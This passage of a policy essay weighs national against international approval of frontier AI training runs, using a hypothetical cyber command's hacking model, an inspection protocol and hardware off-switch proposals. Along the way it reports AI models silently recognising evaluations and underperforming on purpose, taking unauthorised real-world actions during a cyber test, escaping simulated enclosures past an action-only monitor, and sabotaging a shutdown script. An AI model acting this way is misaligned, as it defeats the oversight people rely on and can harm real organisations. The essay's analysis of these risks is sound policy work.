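Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help because a model can recognize a test or solve a problem without writing its reasoning down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. A Chinese news report on the December findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

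A model that can recognise tests and hide an ability makes both authorities' tests less reliable, and the second test then adds less protection than it would if the two made independent mistakes. Suppose that each test has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the mistakes are independent, both tests will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if the model recognises both tests and hides the same ability each time, the chance that both miss it could be close to 10 percent.

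The cyber command has its own reason to worry, because a model exposed to thousands of practice networks might treat a real hospital's network as another one. In Anthropic's incidents over the summer, models attacked real systems while discounting evidence that the systems were real.

Making a test more realistic would make it harder for the model to recognise, but more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves access on by default. In another evaluation, which was impossible to solve because of a mistake, the institute found a model running code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure.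 A sealed room would prevent this, but it might look more like a test.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. This is probably the best available remedy, but if the model is secret, tools that can reveal a hidden suspicion might also reveal what it learned from intelligence records. Scher and Thiergart think that even with full access, it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model is not underperforming on purpose.

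A reviewer could instead rely on monitoring after approval, but secrecy is a problem there too. The command might disclose its model's actions but hide the reasoning, which would mention targets. The British researchers tested a monitor that had access only to actions. In the weakest of their simulated enclosures, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

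### What do allies already accept?

American companies let the British government's AI Security Institute test their models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their cyber, chemical and biological abilities. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI.

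This shows that a company can let a friendly foreign government look for dangerous abilities without losing control of its product. It is weaker evidence about secret models, because companies grant this access voluntarily and were going to sell the models anyway. Britain and the United States have also shared intelligence for some 80 years, so a British tester who learned something about an American cyber tool would be less of a threat than almost any other foreigner.

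A rival would treat the same test as a chance to spy. A Chinese inspector who watched the command's model work would learn which defences it could beat, and an American inspector in China would learn the same about a Chinese model. An alarming result might also persuade the rival to speed up its own programme. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors in under escort. The inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, but it is harder to arrange an inspection of a model that reveals so little.

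### An inspection of the cyber command's model

Suppose the reviewer had let the laboratory train the model on condition that it could inspect the result before the command used it. An inspection with today's methods might work like this:

1. The reviewer names twelve specialists, and the government rejects up to six. The other six live on site without phones until the work is finished.
2. They choose one of the command's declared copies at random and check that its fingerprint matches the copy in the test room.
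3. The reviewer supplies the computers in the room, and the government guards the door. Both sides watch the destruction of the disks at the end.
4. The reviewer brings a sealed practice power grid and hospital network with flaws it has planted itself, so that the logs need not contain flaws the government is saving.
5. The specialists test the model with its refusals off, and again after some retraining meant to bring out hidden skill. In a further 300 runs they give it one network to attack and place a forbidden one within reach.
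6. Four answers leave the room, on a form that both sides have read.

If the model entered the forbidden network in 1 percent of runs, it would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without doing so. Those 300 runs would cost about $50,000 in computing if each cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the institute's hardest range. They would take about ten days with 20 running at a time.

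| Who | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The six specialists | How the model attacks the practice networks | Targets, past operations or the weights |
| The international body | Whether the model reaches the cyber threshold, whether it strayed, whether the copies matched and whether the weights' storage met the agreed standard | How the model succeeded, or by how much |
| The government | The four answers and the outline of the test | The flaws planted for the next inspection |

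The specialists would learn more than the government would like, but the reviewer still wouldn't get all the information it needs. The command could keep an undeclared copy of the model elsewhere or retrain the model the day after the specialists left. The model might also have stayed out of the forbidden network because it recognised that it was in an exercise.

The answer about the cyber threshold would be unsurprising, because the government wants a model that can attack a power grid. The answers about straying and storage would be more useful, and the government itself may not be certain of them.

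## Which key should prevail?

Neither key should prevail for every model. The case for an international veto is strongest when the harm could spread from person to person and be irreversible, as with an engineered pathogen. For the cyber command's model, the home state should probably be able to overrule a refusal if it first gives notice and reasons and keeps the weights secure. Either rule will work only if somebody can shut down the computers or impose heavy penalties for defiance.

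### Five possible rules

Under the simplest rule, either the government or the reviewer can withhold its key. If they disagree, the laboratory does not train the model, so the default is caution. The drawback is that a rival with influence over the reviewer could block a model for reasons unrelated to danger.

An override rule would let the home state go ahead after a refusal once it had told the other members and explained why. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a similar bargain between the United States and China, in which each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and allow monitoring, but neither would need permission. He thinks such warnings are less useful than a cap on capability but would still reduce the danger of surprise. Advance notice also creates risks, because a rival that learns of a run may try to sabotage it or speed up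 its own.

Alternatively, the international body could prevail only on a short list of hazards that members agree on, such as help with making a pathogen more contagious. The home state would decide everything else. A government would then know in advance which decisions it was giving up. But the list would go out of date, and members might take as long to add a hazard as they took to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedule.

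Negotiators could also let the international body make the final decision on civilian models and the home state make it on military ones. This would suit governments, but civilian and military customers often use the same weights.

Finally, permission could be temporary. It might lapse after six months unless both authorities renewed it, so the government would have to make its case again, as with the ozone exemptions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a way to build expiry into the hardware. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a computing budget, and the chip would need a new licence once it had used it up. Expiry can be combined with any of the other rules.

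### An example with invented numbers

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose the government, which holds the national key, approves 60 percent of unsafe training runs because it wants some of them and misjudges others, while the international reviewer, which holds the other key, approves only 10 percent. The reviewer also refuses 20 percent of safe runs, compared with 5 percent for the government.

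If both keys must approve a run and their errors are independent, 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent of unsafe runs go ahead. The keys let through 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 percent of safe runs and block the other 24 percent.

Now suppose that 30 percent of runs take a classified route that needs only the national key. The share of unsafe runs that go ahead rises to (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.06) = 22.2 percent, nearly four times the original 6 percent.

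| Rule | Unsafe runs that go ahead | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| National key only | 60% | 5% |
| International key only | 10% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 6% | 24% |
| Both must agree, but 30% of runs are classified | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Both must agree, but the government overrides a tenth of the reviewer's refusals | 11.4% | 22.1% |

The table shows more unsafe runs going ahead with a carve-out than without one, but a government that cannot get a carve-out may leave the agreement. Suppose it leaves with probability q, after which only the national key applies and 60 percent of unsafe runs go ahead. The expected share without a carve-out is then 0.06 + 0.54q. This exceeds the 22.2 percent expected with a carve-out if q is above 30 percent, which makes the carve-out safer in that case.

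The 30 percent threshold equals the classified share. With the carve-out, 30 percent of runs are certain to avoid the international reviewer. Without it, all runs avoid that reviewer if the state leaves, which has probability q. The comparison therefore does not depend on how good either reviewer is, as long as the international one catches something the national one misses. Negotiators mainly need to estimate how likely the state is to leave and how much work would move into the classified route.

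Each of three changes would raise the 30 percent threshold for q. If an unsafe classified run did three times as much harm as an unsafe civilian run, classified runs would account for 56 percent of the potential harm, and the carve-out would be safer only if q exceeded 56 percent. If the state had a 10 percent chance of leaving even with the carve-out, the threshold would be 37 percent. If laboratories relabelled civilian work until half of all runs were classified, the threshold would be 50 percent.

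Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Washington wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. This exemption made an agreement possible and spared the world most of the fallout, but both countries then moved all their testing underground and continued for more than 25 years.

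An override can be safer than a carve-out. In the example, the reviewer refuses 54 percent of all unsafe runs after the government has approved them. If the government overrode fewer than 30 percent of those refusals, fewer unsafe runs would go ahead than under the carve-out. The reviewer would also see each run before any override and could ask for better security, which it cannot do for runs that a carve-out exempts from review. But a government would save its overrides for the models it wanted most, and those might be the most dangerous.

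The harm done by refusing safe runs depends on how many there are. If a laboratory proposes 100 runs and ten are unsafe, the national key alone lets six unsafe runs through and blocks 4.5 safe ones on average. Adding the international key cuts the number of unsafe runs let through to 0.6 but raises the number of safe runs blocked to 21.6. For each additional unsafe run it stops, the second key therefore blocks about three more safe ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if an unsafe run could cause a pandemic, but not if it would only cause a few more break-ins to company networks.

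The two authorities' errors are unlikely to be independent, especially if a model can recognise both tests. If the government approves every unsafe run that the reviewer misses, 10 percent of unsafe runs go ahead instead of 6 percent, and the national key adds no protection. The share of safe runs blocked could also fall from 24 to 20 percent, because both authorities would refuse the same ones. With the classified route, the share of unsafe runs that go ahead would rise to 25 percent, but the threshold for q would still be 30 percent. The result would be much worse if the reviewer adopted the government's judgement, because its pass rate for unsafe runs would then rise towards 60 percent.

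### The case for the home state

One argument for national priority is accountability. A president who gives up a weapon and then loses a war has to answer to voters, and an international official does not. This is a good reason to let governments decide matters where the harm would fall mostly at home. It is less persuasive for secret programmes, since voters cannot judge what they have never heard of. Even the White House had not heard of the Nevada germ factory. The argument is also weaker where foreigners would suffer if the weights were stolen, because they have no vote.

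A more common argument is that rivals will cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make it most forcefully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They expect American and allied courts to enforce any limits, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure Chinese laboratories ignore them. China is behind in both models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They compare the expected cheating to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

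The paper also argues that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. (According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section that contains this argument.) This is a strong objection to inspecting how a government uses a model, but a weaker one to a rule on training, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

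Past cheating has not always prevented useful agreements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union broke two arms treaties, one by developing a new missile and the other by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States still negotiated the 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, two years before the Soviet Union dealt with the violations. Egel and Vaynman add that a treaty can be worth keeping even if one side cheats. For example, flights under the Open Skies Treaty gave the United States information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014 that it could share without exposing its spies.

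These examples are only partly reassuring about AI. One extra missile or radar did not decide the Cold War, but a secret training run might produce a much larger advantage. But Dodge and Hochberg probably overestimate how tightly a treaty would bind Washington. An American court declined to enforce conditions set by the ozone treaty's members, and American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about cheating too.

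The third argument is deterrence. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep "escalation dominance" by moving as fast as possible and denying China chips, software and talent. Escalation dominance is the ability to win a conflict at any level of violence, so that an opponent has no reason to start or escalate one. An international refusal could deprive a country of that ability, and the reviewer would not have to fight any war that followed.

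A large lead could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind might act early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. If governments expect such sabotage, racing ahead is less safe than it looks.

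Speed also does nothing to protect against a model that disobeys its own operators. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not told to allow a shutdown, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They accept that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, but their remedy is to keep the technology from adversaries, which would not protect an American cyber command from its own model.

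### The case for the international body

The main argument for international priority is that people should have some say over a risk they bear. Finke assumes in his study of AI agreements that the most important risks threaten all of humanity, not only the countries developing AI. In the cyber command example, nine-tenths of the expected loss from theft of the model falls abroad. A government accountable only to its own citizens has little reason to count that loss, even if it is honest and competent.

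An international body does not necessarily represent those people, though. Unelected governments would help choose its officials, and powerful members would try to control it. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, is a way for Beijing to write the rules. If a hostile reviewer refused 60 percent of safe runs in the invented example, instead of 20 percent, the two keys together would block 62 percent of them. The reviewer should therefore have to give reasons based on published criteria, and no single country should be able to force a refusal.

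The other main argument is that each country's exception justifies the next. Suppose six governments each want a hacking model like the cyber command's, which is worth $10 billion to its owner. Each model creates an expected loss of $20 billion worldwide, and each of the six governments bears a tenth of that, or $2 billion. Every government gains a net $8 billion by approving its own model, whatever the others do. But if all six approve, each gains $10 billion and bears $12 billion in expected losses, which leaves it $2 billion worse off than if none had approved.

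The real result could be worse, because much of a hacking model's value is the advantage it gives over rivals, which shrinks when they have such models too. A defender of national priority would reply that restraint achieves nothing because the other five will build their models anyway. In this example, that is correct for a government deciding alone, so it would need a rule that also binds the others.

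Countries without frontier laboratories have the most to gain from such a rule, but they want access to models as well as protection from them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the US Commerce Department has lifted the June controls but could still withdraw access to Anthropic's models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Europe has a similar complaint, but a European Commission spokesman insisted that the EU's own legislation was not up for negotiation, so Europeans may want a say over American models without giving foreigners one over European law.

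Under MIRI's plan, only the United States and China would hold the international key, so these countries would still have no say. A fairer body would give them votes on refusals and guarantee their defenders access to approved models. These countries would also have to accept that the body might refuse a model they wanted to use.

Some of these countries have more leverage than their lack of laboratories suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Most countries have nothing comparable, so they would depend on the voting rules.

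### Does arms control work only between equals?

Some opponents of an international key argue that arms control works only between equals, so a country in the lead should not expect a workable treaty. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) gives a careful version of this argument, claiming that in every bilateral strategic arms treaty, either the two countries were already at parity or one had decided it could not win the competition. START and New START, for example, set the same limits for Washington and Moscow.

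Some nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley suggests that a government that expects its lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly might have no similar reason to accept monitoring. It would be more willing if it thought its lead was temporary.

Countries can agree to limit arms even when they are unequal in strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set battleship quotas for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in a ratio that The National Interest's *The Five Most Important Arms-Control Agreements* gives as 18:18:10:6:6. Britain, Japan and the United States each had a reason to stop building. Britain could not afford to match American shipbuilding, Japan's plans would have overwhelmed its economy, and Congress was reluctant to pay for new battleships.

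Costlow (2022) objects in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that treaties like this mostly ratify decisions governments have already made. That may be true of the battleships, but a treaty can still help governments that want to stop and are unsure whether their rivals will. The unequal quotas did not last, since Japan announced in 1934 that it would end the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is even more unequal, but it has lasted more than half a century.

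Equality is not enough for an agreement either. The United States and Russia had roughly equal strategic forces, but New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. It expresses doubt that the old treaties could be rebuilt among three nuclear "peers".

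Experts disagree about whether a larger American lead in AI would help secure a deal with China. McGuire, who worked on arms control and AI policy in the US government, thinks it would. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimated that China was about eight months behind. In his view, tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, which would make China more willing to negotiate and more afraid of being caught cheating. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

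The naval treaty gives each of them some support. Japan signed on unequal terms when it could not afford a race, and gave notice when it would no longer accept them. A country that is behind may agree to an inferior position for a while, but the agreement should allow for the balance to change.

A two-key rule would be awkward for the leading country because it would apply the same test to countries with unequal AI capabilities. American laboratories would reach a dangerous threshold first, so the earliest refusals would fall mostly on them, while Chinese laboratories could keep improving until they reached it too. Washington would be giving up some of its lead in exchange for a limit on what China could build later. It might accept that, but only if it feared American models as well as Chinese ones.

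### Who can stop the computers?

A refusal can stop a training run in two ways. Somebody can switch off the computers, or the government can decide that defiance would cost more than the model is worth. In the earlier example, the government gains $8 billion by ignoring the refusal. If other countries had a 50 percent chance of discovering the run, the penalty would have to be more than $16 billion to deter the government. With an 80 percent chance, just over $10 billion would be enough.

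Stopping a declared data centre is technically easy. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if the monitoring equipment can't determine what the chips are doing, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. The paper leaves open how countries should respond once they detect a violation. At a military site, the people guarding the switch would work for the government that wanted the model, so the reviewer would still need that government's cooperation or a credible threat against it.

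Finding hidden computers is much harder. According to the same paper, satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. By the figures used earlier, these could repeat GPT-4's training run in a little over three weeks. Other countries could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that even after more research, about a million might remain unaccounted for.

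Several proposals would build shared control into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that enforces rules on the main one. The chip's owner, or a group of states together, could set those rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would instead spread thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip, so that an owner could not bypass the lock by disabling one part. A later version might require cryptographic approval from several independent parties before the chip would run.

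With such chips, the home state and the international body could each hold an actual key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the chips could be set to stop working unless a trusted body kept renewing their licences. The chips might also prevent anyone from copying the weights to ordinary chips. That would address theft, the risk outsiders would worry about most in the cyber command's case.

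None of this would help with a refusal in 2027, because new chips take years to design and replacing the old ones takes longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates export controls as usable now but finds that hardware-enforced licensing still needs research. Armies would resist a foreign lock on their computers, and the keys would become a target, because a thief might be able to use one to shut down another country's AI.

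Until such chips exist, the main penalties would be economic and diplomatic. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more to a country that needs trade and allies than to one that thinks it is about to win a decisive advantage. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could also penalise a violator by withholding equipment, memory and chips, but they depend on the United States for their defence and would be reluctant to threaten it.

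### How would the rules apply to cyber and biology?

The same rule can work well for one kind of model and badly for the other, as the table shows for the cyber command's hacking model and the defence ministry's model for designing pathogens.

| Rule | Hacking model | Pathogen-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Either key can refuse | The command may have to wait about half a year for a similar open-weight model | The ministry could lose vaccine research as well, unless the reviewer approves it separately |
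| Home state can override | Other countries can use the notice period to patch software | Other countries probably cannot develop and distribute a vaccine in time |
| International body prevails on listed hazards | Attack and defence need the same skills, so a precise list is hard to write | Members can list specific work, such as making a disease more contagious |
| Separate civilian and military authority | The same weights may serve the command and the public | The military has no lawful offensive use to protect |
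| Temporary permission | The model soon becomes obsolete, so expiry costs the government little | Expiry cannot erase a design that someone has already copied |

For the hacking model, the home state should be able to override a refusal, but only for a fixed period and under security conditions it cannot waive. The command would state its general purpose without naming targets, store the weights at an inspected site and apply again after six months. An override is risky because the reviewer may be right that the model will stray into a hospital's network. But a veto on one country's model would delay the spread of similar skills only briefly, and it might drive the country out of the agreement. The case for a veto would be stronger if the rule bound every leading developer.

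For the pathogen model, the international body should have the last word on work that creates contagious pathogens or makes them more dangerous. A national override would protect no lawful weapon and would leave other countries no time to prepare. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on this rule. McGuire doubts that China would keep most promises about AI, but he accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using it to make a biological weapon. Vaccine and detector work should need only the national key, so the ministry has less reason to oppose the rule.

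Hardware could also enforce the biological rule more precisely, at least on chips with the new locks, which might be able to recognise and block some kinds of risky biological data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, however, that a chip cannot tell whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them.

The biological veto would be harder to enforce on ordinary chips. A frontier hacking model needs a large data centre, but some specialised biological tools need fewer than 10²² operations to train. About 100 H100s could train one in just over a day. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a data centre of that size fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. For these tools, the international body would have to rely more on controls over DNA synthesis and laboratories than on its power to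 refuse a training run.

Many frontier models will have both cyber and biological abilities. The cyber command might order a model for breaking into networks and receive one that can also redesign a virus. The command should not be able to use its cyber override to avoid the biological veto. The laboratory could remove the biological ability and resubmit the model, but the reviewer would have to check that a little retraining would not restore it.
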